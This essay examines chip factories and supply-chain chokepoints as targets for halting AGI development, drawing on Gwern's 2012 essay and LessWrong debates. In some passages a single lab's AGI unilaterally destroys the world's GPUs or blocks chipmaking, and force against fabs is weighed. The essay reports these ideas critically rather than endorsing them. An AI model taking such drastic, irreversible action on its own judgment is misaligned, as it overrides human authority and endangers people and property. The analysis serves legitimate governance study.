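# Semiconductor chokepoints as narrower targets for stopping AGI development

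## Pivotal acts, AI chips and the factories behind them

Semiconductor chokepoints are steps in chipmaking that very few suppliers can perform and no newcomer could soon take over. They matter to the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because the most capable AI runs on specialised processors such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* traces almost all of these processors to a single manufacturer in Taiwan. Tens of millions of them are already in use, spread across many buildings and owners, but only a few plants make them. If someone wanted to stop AGI development, would the factories be an easier target than the chips?

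Targeting a factory here can mean using force against it, regulating it, controlling who may buy its products or the machines it uses, or agreeing with other governments to shut it down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through hardware, treats control over chipmaking machines, silicon wafers and the building of new plants as the most upstream point for enforcing such rules.

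People who want to stop AGI development believe that AI companies are close to building something they cannot control. Barnett and Scher (2025) make this case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They expect later systems to surpass humanity in every strategically important activity, while researchers still have little understanding of how such systems work and no robust way to steer them. They think human extinction is the likely result. They propose a worldwide halt on frontier AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers can show that it is safe to continue. They concede that governments lack the will for this today and that a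 halt would delay AI's benefits. For now, they call for building the capacity to impose a halt later.

### One actor or many

A pivotal act is a single large action by one actor that would prevent anyone from building dangerous AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, originally defined the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict because almost any project can claim to help a little. Slowing AI by one per cent would not qualify, since it would not change the outcome. The term spread after MIRI published a set of conversations in 2021, and *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests that most people picked it up from context and never read the definition.

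In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, proposed a "pivotal process" instead, in which many institutions and states each bring about part of the same kind of change. Critch agrees that humanity needs to change course and objects only to having one actor make the whole change. A laboratory that planned, in Yudkowsky's phrase, to "burn all GPUs" would frighten its rivals into rushing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders, and it would have good reason to be wary of such employees. A distributed process can happen in steps and would alarm fewer people. Critch does not predict that the coordination would succeed.

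Yudkowsky replied under the essay that a vague plan sounds less scary only because it is vague, and asked what violence Critch's version would require against countries that refused to let others monitor their computers. That is a fair question about any scheme with many participants, and it matters more when there could be more holdouts. A scheme that acts on installed chips has to deal with everyone who owns a large number of them, while one that acts on a chokepoint may have to deal with only one to three suppliers and the governments with authority over them.

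Yudkowsky also claims that no weak pivotal act exists, because keeping every other AGI project in the world from succeeding takes a lot of power. If all those projects depend on the same factory, targeting it might take less power. Whether that would stop them depends on what chips the factory's customers already have and how soon they could find another supplier.

### From a design to a data centre

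*How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the production of AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, into design, fabrication and packaging. Manufacturers then build the chips into servers.

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also lists AMD and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google. The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, where lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds EUV machines. Between exposures, other equipment, from suppliers such as Applied Materials, adds and removes material to build the circuit layer by layer.

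The fab in this case belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced fabrication. Samsung and Intel run the main alternatives. The fab produces a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic.

A logic die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies, and three companies make essentially all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory made up about two-thirds of the leading US chip designers' spending on components by the end of 2025.

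Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The finished units then go to contractors. Nvidia's annual report lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

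Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. The companies best known for AI often rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72 per cent has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

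How narrow each step is can be put in numbers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, to the whole chain. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, with each share in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

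| Layer | Index (Akimitsu) | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | about 10,000 | 1 |

US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. By that standard, the AI companies that draw most of the public debate compete in a fairly open market, while their suppliers' markets are highly concentrated.

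A high score is only a reason to look at a step more closely, because the index does not measure how quickly a second supplier could appear. For example, China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives a score of 9,804. But gallium is a common by-product of aluminium ores, and Akimitsu concludes that the concentration lies in refining capacity, which other countries could build if they chose to pay for it. A second supplier of EUV machines would be harder to establish.

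### Stock and flow

The installed stock is all the AI chips in use or in storage. The production flow is the number of AI chips that factories make in a given period. A factory shutdown cuts the flow but does not stop existing chips from running.

Because AI chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, or multiples of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

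Suppose a stock of 20 million units would grow 2.6-fold every year without interference. Factories initially add units at a rate of 20 million × ln 2.6, or about 19 million a year. The table shows the stock in four cases, in millions of units. It does not account for delays or chips that wear out.

| Case | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 20 | 52 | 135 |
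| Factories keep running but never raise their output | 20 | 39 | 58 |
| Factories stop | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Every existing chip vanishes, factories carry on as planned | 0 | 32 | 115 |

Destroying every AI chip on Earth but leaving the factories alone (the last row) would set the world back by less than nine months, because the factories could produce another 20 million units in that time. The stock is growing so fast that most of the chips that will exist in two years have not been made yet. Stopping the factories would have a much larger effect by the second year, when the world would have about a seventh of the computing power otherwise expected.

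If production halted, the 20 million existing units would still train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that one million is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. AI hardware lasts for several years, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the exact lifespan as controversial. Better methods would also get more out of the same chips. A production halt would therefore limit the amount of hardware, but stopping AGI development altogether would also require dealing with the existing chips.

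The second row moves one step back in the supply chain. If ASML delivered no more machines, the fabs could keep producing chips with those they already own. The row leaves out improvements in chip design, which can let a fab with a fixed set of machines turn out more computing power each year. Cutting off new machines would slow growth, but it would not reduce output until the existing machines failed or needed parts that nobody supplied.

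### What to ask of a chokepoint

How much an interruption at any of these steps would achieve depends on what stops, how soon it stops, how long it takes to replace, and who is able to cause the interruption.

The effect of shutting down one step in chip production depends on how much of that step's output goes into AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Losing CoWoS would therefore affect little besides AI. Losing TSMC's advanced fabs would also cut the supply of chips for phones, personal computers and networking equipment, so shutting them down would be far more damaging and far harder to get anyone to agree to.

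New chips could keep entering service for about seven months after fabrication stopped, or about five months after packaging stopped. TSMC makes a logic die roughly sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly eight weeks before, and installation can take another three months. Anyone with a stockpile of memory or finished chips would have longer. A ban on lithography machines works even more slowly, because it affects factories that are not yet complete.

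Another factor is rebuild time, the time it takes to restore or replace the lost capacity. Barnett and Scher discuss a related measure, breakout time, which is how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip like the H100 in breach of an agreement, given the factories and tools each has at the start. Whether a delay is long enough depends on its purpose, and Barnett and Scher think that making advanced AI safe may take decades of research. Disabling a chokepoint that rivals can replace in five years would be a pivotal act only if a five-year delay were enough to change the outcome.

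*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, argues that a halt is feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips through this narrow supply chain over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and could pool their work over a network. But both proposals assume that the governments with authority over the factories want to take part. The Netherlands can use an export rule to forbid ASML to ship a machine. A state without that authority would have to persuade the Dutch government, pressure it or use force, and the same holds for Taiwan's fabs and South Korea's memory plants. An AI company or a private group has no legal power over any of them.

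## Gwern's 2012 case for slowing computing at the factories

The idea of slowing AI by targeting chip factories is older than the current boom in AI chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), a long essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen (who publishes as Gwern), examines whether it could work. Branwen has since revised the essay, so some of its figures date from 2017 or later.

The essay is mainly about brain emulation, also known as uploading, which means running a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Many people at the time considered uploads untrustworthy and a possible threat to human survival. The argument runs as follows:

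1. Brain emulation needs far more computing power than existed in 2012.
2. Getting that much power requires chips to keep improving at the pace of Moore's law.
3. Chips keep improving only if ever more advanced fabs turn out cheap processors in large numbers.
4. The most advanced fabs are few, very expensive and within the reach of governments.
5. Worldwide regulation of fabs could therefore delay brain emulation.

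Governments could withdraw research subsidies, regulate the fabs or penalise companies that kept improving their chips. Gwern examines only whether this is feasible. Slower computing would hold back economic growth, and slower growth also causes deaths. Gwern does not argue that this harm is worth accepting.

Anthony Berglas had already proposed making faster chips illegal, with controls like those on nuclear fuel. Gwern found this proposal after writing the essay, and adds that Berglas no longer believes restricting hardware could prevent AGI.

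### Moore's law and brain emulation

Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern uses the term more loosely to mean the steady fall in the price of computing power.

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail it has to reproduce. The estimates in the essay run from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Supercomputers were projected to reach the lower figure by 2019 and the higher one by 2111. These dates assume about 83 doublings in supercomputer speed over 92 years, or one every 13 months. Governments had between seven years and nearly a century to act, depending on which estimate was right.

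AGI written from scratch might need as much computing as a brain emulation, or much less if programmers found efficient methods that evolution had missed. Slower hardware would therefore make emulation less likely to arrive before AGI. In 2012, regulating fabs looked like a way to change which technology came first, and only slowing both hardware and software would clearly delay both technologies.

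Gwern argues that Moore's law could be stopped even though it had held for about 60 years, because nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had subsidised chip research, and no major war had struck the main chipmaking countries. States had given up important technologies before, as when Ming China ended its great sea expeditions and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms.

### The rising cost of fabs

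Moore's second law, also called Rock's law, holds that the cost of a fab doubles every three or four years. The costs given in *Slowing Moore's Law* rose more slowly, doubling roughly every seven years, from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. A 2012 estimate put the cost of a later plant, TSMC's Fab 15, at more than $9.3 billion. In 2017 the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries estimated that a fab would cost $10–12 billion for the next generation of chips and $14–18 billion for the one after. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars.

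Companies left the business as costs rose. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with the older 130-nanometre process, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres, the most advanced level in 2012. Fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's chip production.

Gwern compares the chip industry to a bow tie, with the fabs as the knot. Many designers, toolmakers and materials suppliers feed into a few fabs, and the chips then go into products of every kind. Living cells have a similar structure, in which a huge variety of processes run through one energy-carrying molecule, ATP. Anyone who wants to speed up or slow down such a system has the most leverage at the knot.

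Gwern thinks economies of scale are too strong for regulation to push the industry into smaller, scattered plants. Manufacturers make better chips at lower cost as they gain experience, so small plants would make worse, more expensive chips, which would slow progress as the regulators intended. Secret production is also unlikely because a competitive fab, unlike a drug laboratory, which can be small and simple, is one of the largest construction projects in the world.

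Gwern was right about the direction of the industry, as TSMC's dominance shows. But the industry concentrated while companies were free to seek the lowest cost. A government that wanted chips for its own security might accept high prices and poor yields. In a 2003 paper on US national security that Gwern quotes, a government-owned fab is dismissed as expensive and likely to fall behind within a generation or two of chips, but falling behind matters less if older chips are good enough for the purpose.

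The essay also raises the possibility that rising costs would end Moore's law without regulation. One analyst it cites expected new processes to become too expensive for volume production from 2014. Gwern doubted that a chipmaker could survive the loss of one or two fabs, and noted that TSMC's revenue in 2010 was $14 billion. TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) gave a capital budget of $28–32 billion for that year, at least twice the company's 2010 revenue. Money is now a smaller obstacle to replacing a lost fab, though construction still takes years.

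A reader who commented on the essay in 2012 thought the size of the companies didn't matter, because investors will pay for a new fab if they expect a good return, even if the old one's owner has gone bankrupt. By that reasoning, a single loss would not deter investors for long, but a lasting rule against advanced chips could.

### Why states could do it and terrorists could not

Gwern concludes that only a state or group of states could slow Moore's law at the fabs. States have armed forces, working institutions and influence abroad, and in 2012 all the leading fabs stood in the United States or allied countries.

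Gwern argues that terrorism would fail. Fab owners could afford good security, and terrorist groups are bad at choosing goals, keeping to them and winning concessions. Governments would suppress any group that tried. Even a successful attack would set the industry back by years rather than decades, because companies would expand their other plants and rebuild elsewhere. Gwern also calls terrorism an irrational choice for anyone worried about AI. When many people judge a danger separately, the people most willing to act alone tend to be those who overestimate it most, which is called the unilateralist's curse.

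Gwern did not expect states to use force either. When the United States was the only nuclear power, it had a strong reason to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb but still chose an arms race over an attack. The case for attacking fabs to delay AGI is weaker, so Gwern was almost certain that no state would ever do it. The remaining option is regulation, which depends on the consent of the countries that have the fabs.

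### How quickly chip production recovers

Gwern cites industrial accidents and a flood to show that interruptions matter. In July 1993 a fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used to package memory chips. Two reports in the essay give the plant's share as 60 per cent and more than 90 per cent. The price of memory on the open market rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. Repairs took more than four months, although the industry found plenty of alternative resins within a week.

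A shortage of memory chips then lasted until the end of 1995. Gwern takes this as a sign that the fire had lasting effects, but admits that its real impact is hard to judge. Jim Handy, an analyst quoted in the essay, thinks the fire made a mild shortage severe but that other factors prolonged the shortage.

Toshiba's flash memory plant at Yokkaichi, Japan, stopped on 8 December 2010 and resumed full operation two days later. The company warned that its shipments could fall by up to 20 per cent in January and February. Gwern writes that the stoppage cut world production by 7.5 per cent for the quarter, but the analyst who produced that figure applied it to two months and expected no effect over the whole year. TrendForce's *1H’Dec. mainstream MLC NAND Flash contract price rebounded 3-11%* (2010) put the maximum loss at 5 per cent of the world's first-quarter supply.

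A stoppage at the same site on 15 June 2019 did more damage. Western Digital (2019), Toshiba's partner there, expected to lose about 6 exabytes of flash memory, which was about half of what it normally received in a quarter, according to Shilov (2019), in *Western Digital*. Gwern puts the loss at about 16 per cent of the world's output for the quarter. Nearly all the equipment was working again by the end of July.

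Later cases fit the same pattern. On 19 March 2021 a fire damaged a factory belonging to Renesas, a Japanese maker of microcontrollers. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) reported 23 affected machines. Production restarted after four weeks at just under a tenth of its former level, and the company hoped to reach full capacity by the end of May. It reached full capacity on 24 June, about fourteen weeks after the fire, and expected shipments to recover in the third week of July (Renesas, *UPDATE 10*, 2021).

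TSMC's fabs have recovered from earthquakes much faster. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Taiwan on 3 April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its tools working within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It scrapped some unfinished wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. Another earthquake in January 2025 cost the company about NT$5.3 billion, but TSMC (2025) left its forecast for the year unchanged.

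The most recent test was at TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older types of chip. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit the region on 28 July 2026, according to Liu's *TSMC Kumamoto fab faces first major quake test with chip-material supplies secured* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reported that the fab was fully back to normal within a week.

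Chip production therefore tends to resume within days or months. But no company in these cases lost a complete leading-edge fab, so they are not evidence of how long it would take to replace one. They are also a poor guide to regulation, because after an accident the owner, the suppliers and the government all want the plant to reopen. A ban would last for as long as governments enforced it.

### Hard drives after the Thai floods

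The strongest evidence in *Slowing Moore's Law* for a lasting setback is the October 2011 flooding of factories in Thailand that had about a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard drives. Evertiq's *Thailand floods cost Western Digital over $200 million* (2011) reported Western Digital's forecast that the industry would ship about 120 million drives in the last quarter of the year, against demand for 170–180 million.

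Western Digital shipped 28.5 million drives that quarter, down from 52.2 million a year earlier, according to the trade magazine TWICE. Its shipments rose to 44.2 million the next quarter, when its chief executive said it could meet demand again, the Orange County Business Journal reported. The industry's total volume recovered by September 2012, less than a year after the floods.

Prices took much longer to recover. Kryder's law is the storage counterpart of Moore's law, and in Gwern's version the price of a given capacity halves every year. Gwern had paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte drive in March 2011 and expected 3 terabytes to cost about $50 a year later. The cheapest 3-terabyte drive instead cost $200, which Gwern counted as a two-year setback. In August 2012 the price was $150, and Gwern forecast that it would halve each year. The table compares the forecasts with what a dollar actually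 bought.

| Date | Forecast, gigabytes per dollar | Actual | Actual as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 | 84% |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 58% |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30.0 | 56% |
| August 2014 | 79.0 | 33.0 | 42% |

The drive Gwern bought before the floods offered 29 gigabytes per dollar. Buyers could not match that price again until about March 2014, three years after the purchase.

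Some of the shortfall arises because Gwern assumed too steep a trend. The essay quotes figures from Backblaze, an online backup company that buys hard drives in bulk. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by 45 per cent between January 2009 and January 2011, or about 26 per cent a year, so the prices it paid were not halving annually even before the floods. The decline did slow later, to about 14 per cent a year between January 2015 and January 2017.

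The floods may not have caused the slowdown. Hard-drive makers were merging at the time, and Gwern accepts that the resulting loss of competition may have kept prices high. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) describes how a dozen global manufacturers became three in 20 years. Western Digital expected to complete a $4.3 billion acquisition in March 2012, while it was still repairing its factories.

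Hard-drive technology was also reaching its limits. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013), a report on physicists' computing needs, concluded that 30 years of exponential growth in capacity per dollar were almost certainly over. Industry experts did not expect the next big improvement in capacity until near the end of the decade.

Gwern replies that every industry has peculiarities of this kind, and that outsiders cannot know beforehand which ones will delay a recovery. This is a good reason not to assume that chipmaking would recover quickly, but it gives a government no basis for predicting how long the delay would last.

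### Would the chipmaking countries agree?

Gwern uses nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent for controlling fabs. At the start of the nuclear age, most people expected the bomb to spread from country to country. By Gwern's count, only eight countries had it 67 years after Hiroshima, and several others had given up their weapons or programmes.

Keeping Moore's law going would be harder than building a nuclear bomb. North Korea became a nuclear power with a few crude weapons. To match the pace of chipmaking, it would have to keep doubling the explosive power of those weapons until they far exceeded anything the United States or Russia ever built. Gwern infers that governments can suppress the most advanced technology more easily than decades-old designs.

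In the 2012 comments, the reader who had raised the point about investors objected that the difficulty was political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed no controls on the five countries that already had nuclear weapons. The treaty protected their advantage, and they had the power to enforce it. A ban on better chips would hurt every country that signed it, even those that only bought computers. The reader argued that the major producers would never agree, and that if they did, China would go ahead with its own programme.

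Gwern answered that people had been just as sure nuclear non-proliferation would fail. A country also gains less from making chips than from making nuclear bombs, because chips are easy to trade and most of the benefit goes to whoever uses them. Gwern asked how many decades China would need to catch up if it could buy nothing from the hundreds or thousands of specialised foreign suppliers that a modern fab depends on.

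This reply covers what would happen if one country defied a ban that the others were enforcing, but not why the producers would impose such a ban on themselves, which was the reader's main objection. Gwern considered Chinese consent a remote possibility. China's government relies on economic growth for its authority and regards international agreements as part of a system stacked against it, and the country's chip companies would lobby to protect their investments. The designer of China's Loongson processor expected to match Intel by about 2031, after which the United States and its allies could no longer control every leading fab.

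### The hardware that did not yet exist

Part of the argument applies to AGI better now than it did in 2012, when Gwern expected brain emulation to depend mainly on hardware and AGI mainly on better algorithms. Today's AI companies need enormous numbers of chips even though they are not copying brains, so a limit on chip production would affect them directly.

The essay's weakest assumption, in hindsight, is that the necessary hardware had yet to be built. If no existing computer could run a dangerous system, freezing progress in chips would be enough to prevent one, without anyone having to deal with the machines already in use. But by the essay's own forecast, supercomputers would reach the lowest estimate of the computing power needed for a brain emulation by 2019. The AI chips installed since then may already be enough for AGI, and closing the fabs would not remove them.

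## The 2021 and 2022 debate over destroying fabs instead of GPUs

Ten years after Gwern's essay, people who feared AGI were arguing about chip factories again, this time as a less extreme alternative to Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act, "burn all GPUs". Several readers asked why anyone would target the chips when so few plants make them.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky writes that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expects five other projects to be able to build an AI that could destroy the world two years after the first project can. If all the powerful actors held back, he argues, weaker ones would still gain that ability later, and only a complete worldwide halt to both hardware and software progress would prevent that.

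Yudkowsky concludes that the first project to build AGI must use it to stop the others. He uses "burn all GPUs" as a rough example of how powerful that AGI would have to be, and calls it a mild overestimate. In the example, the AGI would build nanomachines that spread around the world to find and destroy the chips. Yudkowsky does not recommend this, because nanomachines operating in such a complicated environment would be needlessly hard to align, meaning it would be hard to make them reliably do what people want.

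Yudkowsky believes that no weak pivotal act is possible, meaning one that stops every other AGI project using an AI too weak to be dangerous, and that people cannot already do without AI. If a government can already close the fabs without AI, doing so is therefore not a counterexample. But Yudkowsky also thinks people cannot solve the problem today, because the actors who oppose them are about as strong as they are. In *On AGI Ruin*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz restates the claim more broadly, saying that every known pivotal act that would prevent further powerful AGIs requires a powerful AGI. This broader version would be false if governments closed the fabs without such an AGI and that was enough.

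### What ten years would be worth

In November 2021, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AGI takes place, named a nuclear strike on every chip fab in the world as a candidate for a pivotal act. The comment was part of a discussion of one of the conversations MIRI had just published, between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher.

Yudkowsky answered that this would be big but not pivotal. A generation later, either people would have rebuilt the fabs and would face the same danger, or algorithms would have improved so much that the old GPU server farms could run an AGI. The world would be in a different situation, but not obviously a better one.

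The commenter replied that ten years would mean a great deal to anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years. It would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. But someone who expected AGI in twenty years would gain only 50% more time, and the harm would be just as terrible. Both sides used ten years as a round number without working out how long it would take to build a new fab.

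The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky would accept only a solution to alignment as pivotal. Part of the trouble was that Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky had explained many of his terms, used "pivotal" for both good and bad events, including a hostile AI taking over the universe. On 16 November, Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, edited the Arbital page with Yudkowsky's agreement so that "pivotal act" covered only good events, those that decisively settle a win or make one much more likely.

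The commenter judged that destroying every fab would be a borderline case under the new definition. Arbital's own borderline cases had included a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies. The comparison seems fair because the result in both cases depends on what people do afterwards.

Yudkowsky then described an example that would count, in which nanomachines melted all the GPU farms and also prevented anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development would stop until somebody chose to lift the block, whereas destroying the GPU farms once would only cause a short and costly delay.

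Most of the effect in this example comes from the ban on new systems, because working factories would replace the lost chips within months. Another LessWrong commenter likewise argued that melting the GPUs is not pivotal unless something keeps people from making more. A plan to burn all GPUs therefore already includes a plan to control the fabs, and the people who proposed targeting fabs alone were in effect asking whether controlling the fabs would be enough.

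### What a state could already do

In June 2022 another commenter asked whether bombing all sufficiently advanced fabs was a pivotal act that the US government could carry out right away, without AGI. The commenter thought existing hardware was plausibly too weak for AGI, and that even if it wasn't, ending hardware progress would slow AGI development a lot.

Advanced fabs are attractive targets partly because there are so few of them. A GPU-burning AI would have to find and recognise millions of chips in data centres, offices and homes. A participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that ordinary processors (CPUs) can do much of the same work. Chip designers could also study how the nanomachines identified their targets and design AI chips they would not detect. An advanced fab is too large to hide or disguise. Closing the leading-edge fabs would also stop the supply of new advanced CPUs,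 so AI companies could not switch to those.

The table compares what the different plans would take.

| Plan | What it requires | Who could do it with existing means | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn all GPUs once | Finding and destroying millions of chips in many countries | Nobody | The fabs, which would make more |
| Burn all GPUs and prevent new ones | The same, plus lasting control over chipmaking | Nobody | CPUs, and people who want to rebuild |
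| Destroy the advanced fabs | An attack on a few sites, readiness to repeat it, and acceptance of the risk of war | A major military power | All installed chips |
| Close the advanced fabs by law or agreement | The consent of the governments that host them | Those governments | All installed chips, and plants that could restart |

Destroying or closing fabs takes much less capability than burning all GPUs, and some states have been able to do it for decades. Destroying them could start a war. Closing them by law would avoid that, but a government that changed its mind could reopen the intact factories much faster than anyone could rebuild destroyed ones.

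Neither would affect the chips already installed, and that stock has grown since the exchange. The commenter wrote before Nvidia's H100 and its successors came into wide use, so a claim that existing hardware is too weak for AGI would need much stronger support today.

Another comment, under *AGI Ruin*, traces the disagreement to a different assumption. The commenter considered a strike on every fab weakly pivotal because they believed a hardware shortage was holding AI back, and said Yudkowsky thought the missing piece was a clever algorithm. The two views are compatible, because better algorithms reduce the hardware an AGI needs. Destroying the fabs would help only until someone rebuilt them or algorithms improved enough for the installed chips to suffice, whichever came first.

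### If states can do it, why haven't they?

The person who answered the June question was fairly hopeful about pivotal acts that need no AI, but doubted that the United States would carry out this one. It was unclear what would have to change before its government agreed. The government would also need to keep enough legitimacy to go on bombing any rebuilt fabs. Other great powers might consent, or the attack might start a third world war. Chipmaking might also continue in secret.

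The writer then considered whether the world would be better off with less computing power. Humanity could probably manage with 2010s hardware, and even defend itself against asteroids, so the writer favoured legitimate ways of slowing hardware progress. But nobody had a plan for using the extra years to make progress on alignment.

That objection is harder to answer than it looks, because alignment researchers learn from existing AI systems. Many people expect their work to become easier as AI becomes more capable. One could argue, for example, that research into how AI models work internally had to wait for the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. If so, stopping hardware progress too early would also delay the research it was meant to allow time for. The writer guessed that greater capability was still harmful on balance, since it also makes dangerous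 uses easier, but wanted to hear arguments on both sides.

The commenter who had raised the question replied that burning all GPUs was no better on any of these points. It would be easier only if building an aligned AGI were easier than convincing the US government that AI threatens human survival, which seemed implausible to the commenter. The commenter also thought secret production was unrealistic because leading-edge fabs cost so much, as Gwern had concluded ten years earlier. The commenter preferred negotiation and regulation to bombing.

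In a comment on *AGI Ruin*, the LessWrong user Vaniver made a similar point about the nuclear version: anyone can look up where the fabs are, and the hard part is obtaining nuclear weapons or convincing a government that has them to use them. Vaniver added that anyone who could persuade a government to do that could surely persuade it to disable the fabs without killing thousands of bystanders.

This is a strong objection to attacking fabs at all. A government convinced of the danger would have better options than force, at least against plants on its own or its allies' territory, and an unconvinced government would not use force either. Governments lack the political will to act, and a smaller target does not create it. The June commenter said the arguments about AI risk had persuaded neither decision-makers nor the commenter.

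Burning GPUs might have one advantage, since an AI company with an AGI would not need to convince anyone beforehand, but the company would still have to survive the aftermath. In the 2021 discussion, a participant predicted that the nearest authority would arrest the team at once and force it to use the AGI for other purposes. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not see how anybody would get into a position to do this in anything like the current world. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The participant doubted that this would help, because a small country that had destroyed so much foreign property would come under enormous pressure and larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI.

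Some AI researchers were less pessimistic about persuasion. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who posts as Vika, commented on *AGI Ruin* that an agreement not to build AGI was difficult but feasible, at least among Western laboratories. She thought it would be more likely after a visible accident or near miss. A laboratory that held back could publish convincing demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, and governments could audit any project that used more than a set amount of computing. These steps don't require control over fabs, though they would be easier to enforce if governments knew where the chips went.

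### How rivals respond to a plan

Critch's case for pivotal processes is about the harm a plan can do before anyone carries it out. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* uses the example of an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with devices that could disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One institution could impose the system on the world, or states and companies could each design, build or install a part. To compare these two approaches, Critch assumes that the system would work.

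Critch expects rivals to rush and take more risks so they can try their own theories of how to make AI safe before another company shuts them down. The plan could therefore cause the kind of accident it was supposed to prevent, even if the company never carried it out.

In a comment under *AGI Ruin*, Critch expected about 15 per cent of the teams that might build AGI, weighted by their chance of success, to destroy the world more or less immediately. Critch took Yudkowsky's figure to be 90 per cent or higher. At 15 per cent, a considerable share of the remaining risk comes from people taking desperate measures to stop other projects. Someone who believed 90 per cent might reasonably accept a desperate plan, though Critch thought endorsing one publicly could make matters worse even then.

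Another reader asked how much extra risk-taking such declarations would cause, given that laboratories already face commercial and military pressure to move fast. Critch needs to answer this, because if competition would make the laboratories hurry anyway, a threat from one of them would add little to the risks they take.

A threat against the fabs would alarm a wider group. It would give companies a reason to stockpile chips and governments a reason to build plants at home. Both responses would weaken the chokepoint before anyone carried out the threat.

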